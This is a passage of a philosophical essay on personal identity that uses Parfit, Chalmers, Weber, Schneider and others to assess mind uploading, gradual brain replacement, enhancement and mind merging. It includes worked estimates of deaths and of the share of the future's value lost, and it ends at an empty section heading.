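Parfit's argument creates a problem for people who look forward to being uploaded. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" describes a life of astonishing happiness and is signed "Your Possible Future Self". It appeals to readers because they hope to have that life themselves. Weir argues that, if Parfit is right, this hope makes sense only on the further-fact view, on which someone in that future either is you or isn't. But transhumanists explain how you could get there by saying that a person survives as long as certain patterns of information do, which assumes that there is no further fact.

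One response is to keep the pattern view and explain why survival is still worth wanting, as Sosa, Johnston and Lewis tried to do. Another is to accept the further fact and find a reason to think that identity would carry over to the upload. Chalmers argues for this by imagining the brain being replaced a little at a time, but Weir rejects his argument. Some transhumanists expect a superintelligent AI to work out which procedures preserve identity, but Weir doubts that more computing power would help. If the further fact is independent of all the physical and psychological facts, nobody can calculate it from them. Engineers would then be guessing which procedures preserve identity, while religious believers who hope for resurrection can trust God to bring back the right people.

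Transhumanists could also stop promising survival and recommend uploading for the sake of the continuities themselves. Weir thinks this would appeal to few people, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. Those who do value the continuities have reason to keep them strong, and so to prefer modest enhancements to radical ones.

The dilemma depends on Parfit's claim that survival would matter much less without a further fact, which is open to doubt. Couples don't usually love each other less after learning that hormones play a large part in love, and people might likewise care no less about survival after learning that there is no further fact. But if Weir is right, the dilemma affects how we judge a future of uploads as well as whether we want it. On the pattern view, uploads can easily preserve everything there is to preserve, and less is at stake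 if they don't. On the further-fact view, survival matters as much as people ordinarily think, but nobody can check whether it has happened, because the uploads could all report that the scan went well even if it had ended eight billion lives.

### Eight billion deaths and 10¹⁶ lives

The accounts give very different death tolls for the same three procedures:

| Account | Destructive scan, one upload each | Harmless scan, one upload each | Destructive scan, two uploads each |
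|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | 8 billion | None | 8 billion |
| Psychological, normal cause only | 8 billion | None | 8 billion |
| Psychological, any reliable cause, no branching | None | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Closest continuer | None | None | 8 billion |
| Branching identity | None | None | None |
| Type identity | Every token, no type | None | Every token, no type |
| Further-fact view | Unknowable | Probably none | Unknowable |

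Suppose the worst case for the destructive scan, in which everybody dies, but the uploads go on to have exactly the future that humanity would have had. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. A billion people at a time for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each.

Against that total, the deaths come to

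8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 8 × 10⁻⁷,

or less than one part in a million. This counts each death as the loss of a whole life and gives the uploads no credit for living in the dead people's place. Greaves's formula requires the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, and even her lower figure of 50 per cent is more than 600,000 times as large. So an animalist who uses her definition should say that the scan killed every human being and was not an existential catastrophe. On an equivalence view, by contrast, the deaths are what make extinction bad, so the same scan was as bad as any extinction that killed everyone just as painlessly. These two evaluators can agree about every physical fact, and even about who died.

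The calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise have a long future. Suppose again that each person in the scanners had forty good years left, or 320 billion years between them. Those years would make up more than half the value of the future only if it would otherwise have contained fewer than 640 billion good years, or eighty years at a population of eight billion. Someone who was sure that humanity would die out this century anyway could therefore count the deaths as an existential catastrophe by Greaves's formula. If humanity could expect even a thousand more years at its present size, the deaths would remove only 4 per cent of the future's value.

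An act can be an enormous wrong even if it destroys only a small fraction of the future's value. If animalism is true, a government that forced everyone into the scanners would have murdered the whole human race, but the fraction lost would be the same as if everyone had gone voluntarily.

### Uploads with no experiences

Now suppose that the emulations work perfectly but feel nothing. The program running Ana's scan produces sentences about the soup, but no one feels worried. Even if an unconscious upload could still be Ana, nothing in her future would feel good or bad to her.

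On most views that measure the value of the future by welfare, this would be an existential catastrophe whichever account of identity is true. The uploads' share of the 10¹⁶ lives would be worth nothing, because nobody would be living them. An unconscious civilization might still have some value if fulfilled desires or great achievements are good for someone even when nobody experiences anything, or if it created happy beings, as the unfeeling machines do in Greaves's example. Those who think that human existence does more harm than good might not regret the loss.

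For someone who counts all future welfare equally, a one-in-a-million chance that the uploads are unconscious is worse, in expectation, than the certainty that the scan killed everyone and conscious uploads took over. If the probability that the uploads feel nothing is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × 10¹⁶ lives, which exceeds the eight billion lost in the scan when *p* is above 8 × 10⁻⁷. Nobody has grounds for putting the probability anywhere near that low, so the argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number, which many people distrust. On an equivalence view the same doubt matters much less, because it adds the risk of at most eight billion deaths.

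Asking the uploads wouldn't show whether they were conscious, because a faithful emulation of Ana would say that she was conscious either way. It would be safer to use the harmless scan and keep the human population going until someone found a better test. The no-branching clause seems to make this plan fatal to the people scanned only if their uploads are also people. If the uploads feel nothing, and a person has to be conscious, then the scan creates no second person with a competing claim to be Ana, so she survives.

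## Judging a future of gradual enhancement

Suppose nobody ever builds a scanner. At forty, Ana gets an implant that improves her memory, and a few years later a treatment that lets her manage on four hours' sleep. Her neighbours do much the same. Over the next century or two, people come to think far faster than anyone does now, care about things that nobody now cares about, and have less and less living tissue in their heads. Since no change happens to everyone at once, there is no obvious moment to ask whether humanity has survived.

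This future mixes two kinds of change. One replaces Ana's neurons with silicon that does the same work, so her mind stays as it was and she notices nothing. The other changes the mind itself, which drugs or gene therapy could do even in a brain made entirely of living cells. Animalists have more reason to worry about the first kind of change, and people who value psychological connections about the second.

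### Replacing the brain and keeping the mind

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines that engineers replace 1 per cent of a man's brain with a silicon circuit that works just as the old tissue did. They replace another 1 per cent every month, and after 100 months none of the old brain is left. The man is called Dave. If Dave-0 is Dave at the start and Dave-*n* is the man *n* months later, the argument runs:

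1. At every step, the man after the replacement is the same person as the man before it.
2. If that is true of every step, Dave-100 is the same person as Dave-0, because identity is transitive.
3. So Dave-100 is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing some particular 1 per cent ended Dave's life. Chalmers can then make the steps smaller, down to single neurons. If replacing one neuron could end a person, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without their noticing. Another option is to say that Dave survives to a smaller degree with each step, so the process kills him gradually. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, and it would be strange to conclude that this is slowly killing us.

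Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries about that bad, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a head full of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike bricks, would do the neurons' work, but Weir thinks that citing this difference assumes what Chalmers set out to prove, that a person survives as long as something does the same work. This is a good objection to using the argument on someone who believes in a further fact. It is less of a problem for people who already think that a person survives if their psychology does, because the circuits would preserve it.

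Chalmers also appeals to consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout and no small replacement interrupts his experience, there seems to be a single stream of consciousness, which Chalmers takes as very strong evidence that one person survived. Weir answers that there could be experience at every moment even if the early experience was Dave's and the later experience was a newcomer's. Chalmers expects Dave's family to be convinced that Dave survived, but a perfect replica would convince them just as well.

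### Does it matter how fast it happens?

If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over a few hours or minutes. Chalmers extends this reasoning to the case where engineers replace the whole brain at once. That is very close to the destructive scan, so an argument that starts with the harmless replacement of one circuit seems to imply that everyone in the scanners would survive. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but unsure about instant replacement.

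In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that it makes no sense to treat gradual replacement and scan-and-copy differently. They stipulate that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They reject distance as a relevant difference, because even a device right next to a neuron takes over its work from a few tens of microns away. Over billions of neurons, those gaps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, so a few metres across a laboratory should hardly matter.

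Wiley and Koene's argument about speed has the same form. Even "gradual" replacement would have to be quick. Engineers would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish within 100 days, and a million every second to finish in a day. If slow replacement saves people and fast replacement kills them, then either there is an exact rate at which survival turns into death, or some rates produce a mixture of the old person and a new one. They find both ideas absurd when the resulting brains are identical, and conclude that speed is irrelevant.

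Weber replies in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that the speed of replacement matters for almost everything else. A tree can replace all its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but if every cell vanished and new ones appeared in their places a moment later, the result would be a different tree. Likewise, if a garage replaces a worn part, you get your own car back, but if it scraps every part and builds the same model from new ones, you get a different car.

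Weber explains the difference between gradual and sudden replacement by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A rebuilt Michelangelo statue is a replica, even if the sculptor uses the original marble, because the old statue's states did not cause the new one's in this way. When parts are replaced slowly, each new part has time to join the working whole and become an old part, which helps produce the object's next state. In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 parts are old after ten units. If ten are replaced per unit, only 70 are old, and if all 100 are replaced at once, none are.

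Weber concludes that people could survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement, at least on the common view that a person needs the same continuing brain. He admits that this leaves borderline cases, but accepts them because trees and cars have them too. This seems enough to show that one can consistently prefer the slow procedure. But the three units of time are invented, and nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become part of a brain, or whether it ever would. That doesn't matter on the wider versions of Parfit's account, which accept any reliable cause of continuity. If a whole population replaced its neurons, Weber's view could imply that everyone survived if the work took ten years but died if it took one second, while Wiley and Koene would give the same verdict on both.

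### When has the organism gone?

Many people are inclined to think that they could survive gradually becoming inorganic. Francescotti (2021) points out that this conflicts with animalism if an animal has to stay sufficiently organic. Olson accepts the conflict and says we could not survive the change. Liao argues in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* (2009) that animalists need not agree with Olson.

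The disagreement depends partly on whether something artificial can become part of an animal. Olson denies that a steel hip can, and Pruss argues similarly in *Animalism and Brains*. If doctors replaced a patient's heart with a roomful of machinery, nobody would say that she had grown to fill the room, or that a technician who changed a valve was operating on her. The size of an organ shouldn't matter, so an artificial heart that fit in her chest would seem not to be part of her either.

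If the same is true of silicon neurons, Weber's reply doesn't help this kind of animalist, because the new parts never become old parts. Each replacement makes the animal slightly smaller and the device inside it slightly bigger. But the animal doesn't die when the last neuron in its cerebrum is replaced. Weber notes that the standard biological account doesn't treat the brain as essential to the organism, so someone could lose their brain gradually and survive as long as the rest of the body stayed alive.

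Animalism implies that Ana survives, but the result is awkward. A living human animal would be in her chair, while a device in its skull would be doing the worrying about the soup. The thinking-animal argument relied on the premise that the animal in the chair thinks, which is doubtful here. An animalist could say that Ana is alive but no longer thinks, and that somebody else is talking, but most of her friends would find that hard to believe.

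If devices later took over her breathing, digestion and healing as well, the animal would have no biological life left. An animalist of Olson's kind has to say that she had died by then, though perhaps at no exact moment. On this view, a whole population could die in the same way without any interruption to its work.

### Changing the mind a little at a time

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a range of possible operations on Parfit himself that brings the two kinds of change together. At the near end, surgeons change nothing, and at the far end they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Greta Garbo at thirty out of new matter. In between, they replace a larger and larger share of his cells, so the resulting person is less and less like him in body and mind. Wiley and Koene explain that Parfit built this range from two simpler ones, one that changes only the psychology and another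 that changes only the matter.

The person who wakes up is clearly Parfit at the near end of the range and clearly someone else at the far end. It is hard to believe that a few extra cells in between make the difference between life and death. Parfit concluded that "Will it be me?" is an empty question in the middle of the range, whereas anyone who believes in the further fact has to accept a sharp line.

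Each of Parfit's cases is a single operation, whereas a population that enhanced itself would move along the range over many years. One operation that went all the way to the far end would leave no psychological connections, but small enough steps over decades would leave strong connections from each day to the next. On the psychological account, a person would die in the single operation but could survive the series of steps, even if the person at the end is exactly the same in both cases.

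To see how small changes add up, suppose that 95 per cent of Ana's psychological connections survive each year, and that old connections are as likely to be lost as new ones. After *n* years, 0.95ⁿ of her original connections remain. The table compares this rate with one of 98 per cent, which stands in for an ordinary life, though nobody has measured either rate.

| Years | Share left at 98 per cent a year | Share left at 95 per cent a year |
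|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 14 | 75% | 49% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% |
| 60 | 30% | 5% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.004% |

At the faster rate, fewer than half of Ana's connections remain after 14 years, and about 5 per cent after 60. But the chain never breaks, so on Parfit's criterion Ana is the same person at a hundred as she was at forty, just as an ordinary woman is the same person at eighty as she was at twenty. Chalmers draws the same conclusion about people who end up with a completely different cognitive architecture, as long as they change one component at a time and each stage is reasonably continuous with the last.

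The column for ordinary people makes it harder to object to enhancement as such. On these figures, an enhanced person loses in 24 years what an ordinary person loses in 60. At the ordinary rate, somebody who lived 200 years would keep almost nothing of their present mind, so a treatment that only stopped ageing would eventually have much the same effect. The arithmetic is also the same whether or not the changes are improvements. A woman who gains ten new abilities but stops caring about everything she used to love may have fewer connections with her past than one who becomes a little forgetful.

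### Caring about someone you will become

You may remain fully the same person while your reasons to care about your own future weaken. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea of time-relative interests is one account of this. Your present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how closely your present mind is related to the mind that would enjoy it. McMahan uses the idea to explain why death seems worse for a young adult than for a newborn baby, who has more years to lose but very few psychological ties to them.

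A simple version multiplies the value of the good by the share of connections that remain. For Ana at forty, an ordinarily good year sixty years away would then count for about 17 days if she enhances herself at the faster rate, and about 109 days if she changes at the ordinary rate. The enhanced year would have to be about six and a half times as good to count as much. But if she would be dead by then without the enhancements, the enhanced year is still the better prospect, because the alternative counts for nothing.

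Her concern is weak only when she looks far ahead. Each year she, or the woman she has become, has a nearly full interest in the next year. A population could move steadily towards a future in which its first members had little stake, without anyone having a strong selfish reason to stop.

For an animalist, none of this affects who survives, as long as the organism is alive. Answering a critic, Olson writes that he never denied that non-biological events matter in our lives, only that they affect whether we persist. An animalist may therefore think it terrible that Ana has lost everything she cared about, while still holding that she has survived the loss.

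On the narrative account, the judgment depends on whether the change can belong to the person who changes. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) thinks that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from confusing numerical identity with what he calls narrative identity, meaning a person's values, roles and implicit autobiography. Critics warn that a drug or a gene therapy would alter someone's identity, and that this is a grave matter. The US President's Council on Bioethics, for example, feared that people who used such technologies would risk "turning into someone else". DeGrazia replies that the technologies would alter only narrative identity, and that a change of identity is obviously grave only when it is numerical.

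DeGrazia considers a man who wants an antidepressant to make him more outgoing, and an academic who wants gene therapy to improve her memory and let her sleep two hours less. Some people think personality and intelligence belong to a core that nobody should touch. DeGrazia points out that people already change their personalities with psychotherapy and their children's intelligence with good schools, and he sees nothing wrong with deeper changes if the person freely consents and has a serious reason. He is less sure about abolishing ageing, and admits he doesn't know how to tell whether that would cross a line.

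This is persuasive for the man with the antidepressant. But DeGrazia thinks enhancement preserves numerical identity partly because people will remember their earlier lives and keep most of their intentions and attitudes. After sixty years at the faster rate, Ana has kept hardly any of hers. Her consent is also less reassuring by then, because earlier enhancements have shaped the values by which she judges the next one. For example, if an implant made people keener on implants, they would consent to each new one.

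Schechtman's articulation constraint suggests a better test than consent alone. If Ana at a hundred can explain why she made each change, and how one led to another, she has a good claim to call them her own. The explanation may be too complicated for Ana at forty to follow, but the constraint requires only that Ana at a hundred can give it. If she knows her first forty years only from old files, and can't say why the person in them wanted to change, those years are more like someone else's life than her own.

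Even a change that someone regards as their own can be a loss. Agar argues in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that many of the experiences we value most assume human-level capacities. He says we care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they tell us about human beings, and about our families in distinctively human ways. The philosopher John Danaher had asked why people couldn't reach a posthuman state gradually, with strong links between the stages. Gradual change could avoid a break in a person's history, but if the person stopped caring about Austen or their sister, that would still be a loss, however long it took.

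### Schneider's challenge

*Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) describes the route transhumanists envision. You begin with an internet connection in your retina and extra working memory, become "posthuman" after a few decades of small changes, and by 2600 hardly differ from a superintelligent AI. The route may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide", because some step could remove a property essential to you, and someone else would then enjoy the results.

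She criticizes patternism, the view that you are your overall psychological and computational pattern. She grants that it is easy to apply in extreme cases, where it implies that you could survive having tiny machines repair your ageing cells but not having your childhood erased. She places three other changes between these extremes: a memory chip for law school, a new sense such as echolocation, and the deletion of a bad relationship. Patternism alone doesn't determine which of these you would survive.

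She then asks what happens if doctors replace 1 per cent of your neurons with silicon at each visit. A copy of you on another planet would have your pattern but would not be you. A brain made entirely of new matter seems to her no different from that copy, so you would no longer exist after the last visit, though you clearly would after the first. You would therefore have to stop existing at some critical percentage in between. She finds this absurd and concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

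The argument starts from the same point as Chalmers's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its weakest point is the comparison with the copy, since a brain that took in its new parts one at a time has a causal history that the copy lacks. If Weber is right, that history is what matters. Parfit could say that no critical percentage is needed, because in the middle cases whether the person survives is an empty question. Schneider's example of the law student's memory chip is stronger. A patternist who allows only small changes has to explain what counts as small, although nobody can do that very precisely for ordinary ageing either.

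In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, Hughes (2013) discusses several ways transhumanists have dealt with the problem. One is Walker's (2008) argument in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* that if adding too many neurons at once would end your existence, you have no right to demand an overnight upgrade, but you can ask for a series of small ones that lead to the same result. This takes longer but protects psychological continuity. It doesn't help someone who cares about connectedness, because the small upgrades can still add up to an almost complete change in the person's mind.

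Max More, who founded the transhumanist movement extropianism, thinks a person's identity lies mainly in their values. In his view, people who strongly value transforming themselves can survive a great deal of other change, while people without strong values would lose their identity. Oddly, this means the same implants could preserve the identity of someone enthusiastic about changing themselves but destroy that of someone indifferent. The view also seems to make survival too easy, since a person who valued only change could lose everything else about themselves and still count as surviving.

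Hughes believes that the self is an illusion, so enhancement can't destroy it. He expects societies to develop laws and politics that don't assume personal identity, though he says he can't tell what these would look like. On his view, we have no reason to fear that somebody else will enjoy the future in our place, or to expect that we will enjoy it ourselves.

### A catastrophe without a date

Evolution can turn one species into another without any parent belonging to a different species from its children. People could edit their children's genes a little in each generation, without anyone having to die early. As in evolution, there might be no first posthuman and no last human, even though people at the start and end of the process could not have children together.

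Greaves and Bostrom don't regard a change of species as a catastrophe in itself, but others do. DeGrazia describes a proposal by George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi for an international treaty against inheritable genetic modification. They regard such modification as a crime against humanity because it could lead to a new species, and they think human rights rest on being human. But if the danger is that posthumans or ordinary people would lose their rights, another response is to base rights on something both groups share, such as the ability to suffer or to reason.

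Suppose, though, that the change is for the worse. Greaves's proposed formula measures how much expected value a single event destroys. If each of sixty yearly rounds of enhancement destroyed 5 per cent of the remaining value, together they would destroy about 95 per cent of the original value. Yet no single round would count as an existential catastrophe, because even the lower of her two thresholds requires a loss of 50 per cent.

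The obvious solution is to treat all sixty rounds as one event. This fits ordinary usage fairly well, since a war or a pandemic can last for years and still be an event. Greaves also rejects counting only the harm within the event itself, because most of what humanity loses in an existential catastrophe lies in the long future afterwards. But someone who wants to prevent the catastrophe has to act during one of the rounds, and each round can still look harmless even if all sixty count as one event.

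Another solution is to identify the catastrophe by the loss in expected value. If the first round makes the other fifty-nine almost inevitable, perhaps because people who refuse them can't find work, then most of the loss comes with the first round. That round would then be the catastrophe, even though it introduced a modest and popular product. If the later rounds were already almost inevitable before the first, no round lowers expected value by much, and we have to look for an earlier event that made them so.

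Bostrom's account includes slow declines, since a "whimper" doesn't have to happen at a particular moment. Hughes quotes a later scenario of Bostrom's in which voluntary enhancement and economic competition lead to a society full of intricate and intelligent structures but without "any type of being whose welfare has moral significance". This could happen even if each person only wanted to keep up with others.

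### Telling a loss from a change

Losing 95 per cent of someone's psychological connections differs from losing 95 per cent of the future's value. Ana's descendants could have almost nothing in common with her and lead much better lives than hers, or she could live to see people who resemble her in most respects but can no longer love anyone. Judging whether gradual change is a catastrophe therefore requires looking at more than how different people have become.

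The most important capacity to preserve is consciousness, and it may be the hardest to check. If silicon can't support experience, gradual replacement would end it without changing anyone's behavior. Chalmers argues that this is very unlikely. Experience would have to vanish when engineers replaced one tiny component, or fade while people sincerely insisted that their lives were as vivid as ever, which would make them badly wrong about their own experience. Those who think consciousness needs living tissue can accept the second possibility, because the circuits would produce the same reports whether or not anyone felt anything. As with unconscious uploads, the loss would be a disaster on most theories of value, whether or not the original people survived.

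Other capacities are easier to test, such as the ability to reason about what one ought to do, or to change one's mind when shown a mistake. Enhancement could improve these abilities, but it could also leave people very good at their jobs and unable to ask whether the jobs were worth doing. Whether people have lost that ability doesn't depend on whether Ana at a hundred is the same person as Ana at forty.

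Changes in values are harder to judge. Many slave-owners of 1700 would have regarded today's moral views as a disaster, so disagreement with one's ancestors doesn't prove a loss. A change is more worrying if nobody can give a reason for it, or if the only reason is that a manufacturer found it profitable. Comparing each year only with the year before would miss a slow decline, because people whose values have just shifted will usually approve of the shift. It would be better to compare people's values with those of people several decades earlier, using the earlier people's own accounts of what they valued.

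It matters a great deal whether people can still reverse the changes. Schneider's imagined future includes "Naturals", who have chosen not to enhance themselves. A large enough population of them could notice when enhanced people lost an ability, and could carry on if enhancement went badly. Being able to reverse a change protects the value of the future on any theory of identity, but whether it would save the people who had changed depends on the theory. Engineers might use old records to give Ana at a hundred the mind she had at forty, and her sister could still wonder whether they had brought Ana back or made someone new.

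Theories of identity matter most directly for deciding how many people have died. If animalism is right and no living tissue remains, everyone who began the process has died, whereas on the psychological account they may all have survived. For someone who counts only the interests of people now alive, this difference could determine whether the future was worth having. On McMahan's view, even people who will survive have only a weak present interest in future lives so remote from their current ones, so a wonderful posthuman civilization might be worth little to the people who set out to build it.

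## Judging a future in which minds merge

Enhancement can make people very strange, but it leaves them as separate as they were. Suppose the implant Ana got at forty now connects her to other minds. She could merge with an AI system that gradually takes over more of her thinking, or with Ben or a thousand neighbours until a single mind remembers all their lives. She and the neighbours could also share sights, feelings and plans over a link while remaining distinct people who can switch it off, which need not end anyone's existence. The AI system might replace Ana piece by piece, whereas a merger with the neighbours might preserve nearly everything about her without leaving anyone who is her.

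### Brain implants in 2026

The most advanced implants now on trial let people control machines. Vance writes in *The Merge* that the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, can move a cursor by thinking. In September 2026 Paradromics, another American company, announced that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had used its implant to speak in her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. In March China had become the first country to approve an invasive system for clinical use, according to Chu in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. In November the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work, but Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting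 Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational.

Sotala and Valpola (2012) estimate in *Coalescing Minds* that linking two people's minds would probably take at least millions of connections. For comparison, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres link the two halves of a human brain, and one of the implants they cite had 96 electrodes. Researchers have also sent signals directly from one brain to another, as Danaher and Petersen (2020) report in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, but this falls far short of sharing a mind.

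### Why two people can't both be the merged person

Fusion, in which two people become one, is the reverse of branching. If Ana and Ben fuse and each of them is the merged person, then Ana is Ben. But they were two people before the merger, so at least one of them isn't the merged person and has presumably ceased to exist, though nothing seems to favour Ana's survival over Ben's.

Pruss (2018) sets out four possible answers. Either Ana or Ben might continue, although nobody could know which. They might have been one person all along, either wholly present in two places or with half in each. Or they might both end and a new person begin. The first answer requires a fact about identity beyond memories, brains and bodies, which only the further-fact view allows. If they were one person all along, then whether they are two people today depends on whether they merge next year, which Pruss finds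 absurd. That leaves most believers in strict identity with the last answer, that Ana and Ben both end and a new person begins.

The psychological account needs a small change to avoid the contradiction. Parfit's no-branching clause, as applied to uploading, requires that no second later person continue Ana. A merger produces only one later person, so the clause is satisfied and the criterion makes that person both Ana and Ben. An earlier version, in Parfit's 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, covers merging as well as branching. It treats people at two times as the same person if they are psychologically continuous and nobody who exists alongside either of them is continuous with the other. Ben exists alongside Ana and is continuous with the merged person, so this version doesn't make Ana the merged person.

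Sotala and Valpola call the result of merging Albert and Bob "Albob", and note that some psychological views would count Albob as both men. That is consistent only if being the same person is looser than strict identity, as it is on Wiley's view of branching. Lewis's proposal that people can share stages applies to merging as well as splitting. On that view, Albert and Bob share their stages after the merger, and neither man ends. Uzquiano explains in *Survival and Identity* that if we then count people by identity, there are two throughout, but if we count by identity at a time, there are two before the merger and one after it.

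### Parfit on partial survival

Parfit thinks it is better to ask how much of each person the merger keeps. He imagines two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. No memories need be lost, because the person who wakes up can "quasi-remember" both lives. Quasi-remembering is like remembering, except that the experience may have been someone else's. Compatible tastes and plans can also survive. Parfit likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice. If his partner likes Giotto and intends to visit Padua, the merged person can like both artists and visit both cities. But opposing preferences cancel out. Parfit hates red hair and votes Labour, so if his partner loves red hair and votes Conservative, the merged person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

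Parfit admits that calling fusion death is less absurd than calling division death, because the merged person isn't wholly like either of the originals. He still thinks that "only the very self-satisfied" would see such changes as fatal, since many people welcome treatments that change their characters. He also compares fusion with marriage. People can choose a fusion partner just as carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion", and can have as much control beforehand over what the merged person will do as an engaged person has over what the future couple will do. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that what matters in survival therefore comes in degrees. *Surviving, to Some Degree* goes further and argues that being the same person is itself a matter of degree, whereas Parfit denied that identity is.

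The comparison with marriage is weaker than it looks, because spouses can disagree with each other and either can leave. At the end of a trial fusion, the merged person decides whether to make it permanent, and neither Ana nor Ben is there to be asked separately.

### A thousand people in one mind

Now suppose that a thousand people merge into a mind that keeps 90 per cent of each person's memories and traits. If each of them had 10,000 psychological features, all different from everyone else's, the merged mind has 1,000 × 9,000, or 9 million. For Ana, this gives two very different figures:

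- Share of Ana that the mind keeps: 9,000 ÷ 10,000 = 90 per cent
- Share of the mind that comes from Ana: 9,000 ÷ 9,000,000 = 0.1 per cent

The merged mind keeps about 90 per cent of Ana, so she has lost about as much as she would in five years of ordinary life, at the illustrative rate of 2 per cent a year. But she makes up so little of the mind that she has almost vanished if we judge by her share of it.

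The first figure is the relevant one for psychological accounts. Parfit's connectedness depends on how many links join an earlier person to a later one, and he sets no limit on what else the later person's mind may contain. That seems right, because a six-year-old girl who grows up to be a professor doesn't cease to exist by learning a great deal. Ana's share of the merged mind, by contrast, depends on how many other people join. If a second thousand joined, her share would halve, although nothing of hers had changed.

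Ana's share of the merged mind also matters to her because it affects how much control she has. The owner of a small company who swaps it for a thousandth of a large one may lose no money, but she no longer runs a company. Similarly, Ana's intentions may all survive the merger but rarely determine what the merged mind does.

The 90 per cent figure also obscures a difference between memories and preferences. A merged mind can hold a thousand people's memories, but some of their preferences will conflict, since it can't both love and hate red hair. Suppose that 8,000 of each person's features are memories, which all survive, and 2,000 are preferences on which the thousand people are evenly split. If the merged mind adopts whichever side is slightly stronger, each person keeps about half of their preferences on average. The total is again 8,000 + 1,000 = 9,000 features, or 90 per cent. But Ana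 would also share about half of her preferences with a stranger, and the merged mind would have nearly all the preferences she "keeps" even if she had never joined, because hundreds of other people had them.

If psychological continuity must have the right kind of cause, it is doubtful that these preferences connect the merged mind to Ana. Her memories do, because the merged mind would not have them without her. They alone make up 80 per cent of her features, well over half, so someone who shares Parfit's view could say that she keeps most of what matters even though, strictly, she no longer exists. Someone who thinks, like Max More, that identity lies mainly in values would say that Ana did not survive the merger, even though her memories did.

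### Merging with an AI system

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider 2020) describes an imaginary clinic in 2045 that sells Merge, a series of enhancements that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether she survives depends on her essential properties, the ones she can't exist without. If she is essentially her brain and body, replacing brain tissue with AI components will eventually kill her. If she has a soul, she needs a reason to think that it will stay with the new hardware. On a psychological view, she may survive if her memories and personality don't change too drastically. If there is no self, there is no one whose survival is at stake, so she can decide on other grounds, such as reducing suffering.

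If the AI has no mind of its own, Merge is an extreme form of enhancement and creates no fusion problem, because nobody but Ana has a claim to be the result. If the AI is a person, Ana faces the same difficulty as she did with Ben. In both cases the AI might hold a million times as much information as she does, so the combined system could keep everything about her and still be almost entirely something else.

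*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from a book by Schneider, considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. This requirement rules out survival by uploading, since the upload starts up somewhere else. It is harder to apply to Merge, because Ana's mind would spread into the data centre before it left her head.

Turner and Schneider also discuss a camera worn round the neck that records someone's day, and software that arranges the pictures into a story. Using them may strengthen psychological continuity by recovering memories that the wearer would have lost. But on the narrative view, it could weaken her identity, because a story that software composes is more like a biography than an autobiography. An AI partner that explained Ana's choices to her would raise the same worry.

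They advise customers to treat survival and consciousness as separate questions. Schneider thinks the question about consciousness will be easier to answer, because we could observe patients whose doctors replace some of their brain tissue with a chip. If the chip can't support experience, patients should report that something is missing. But a chip that did all the old tissue's work would leave their reports unchanged, whether or not it supported experience. No comparable test exists for identity, because Ana and a perfect replica of her would both say that they were Ana.

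Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, just as patients often have to see a counsellor before genetic testing. They also advise letting AI supplement healthy brain tissue but not replace it. This is meant to keep a person from ending if we are our brains, though they warn that radical additions might end a person too. The advice does not protect Ana's share of the combined system's thinking, because her brain could stay perfectly healthy while contributing less and less to it.

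### Bodies, life stories and agents

If a thousand people sit at home while implants join their brains into one mind, an animalist can count a thousand living human organisms and no deaths. But if two bodies grow into one, as in Parfit's story, at most one of the animals can survive, since two organisms can't both be identical to one. And if people merge as uploads after a destructive scan, the scan kills all the animals.

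Animalists have trouble explaining who is thinking after minds merge. There is still an animal in Ana's chair, but the thinking goes on in a thousand brains at once. The animalist has to say either that each animal thinks every thought or that no animal thinks any thought alone. Animalists could therefore count no deaths even if the merger left a thousand healthy animals with no minds of their own.

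Danaher and Petersen discuss the philosopher Tim Christie, who stresses that each human is a separate organism, unlike the bees in a hive, and that our moral practices depend on this. Christie accepts that technology might change this separateness. So does Christine Korsgaard, who thinks each of us has to be a single agent for the practical reason that one body can carry out only one plan at a time. This reasoning suggests that a thousand bodies all following one plan would have become one agent.

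The narrative account's verdict likewise depends on whether separate agents and separate life stories remain. People whose minds are only linked can each continue their own story. A fully merged mind would have to make one story out of a thousand childhoods, and some of its memories would be hard to reconcile. If Ana and Ben had once been married, it would remember both walking out on the marriage and coming home to an empty flat. It might explain how both things happened to it, but neither Ana nor Ben would still be living their own life.

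### The case for merging

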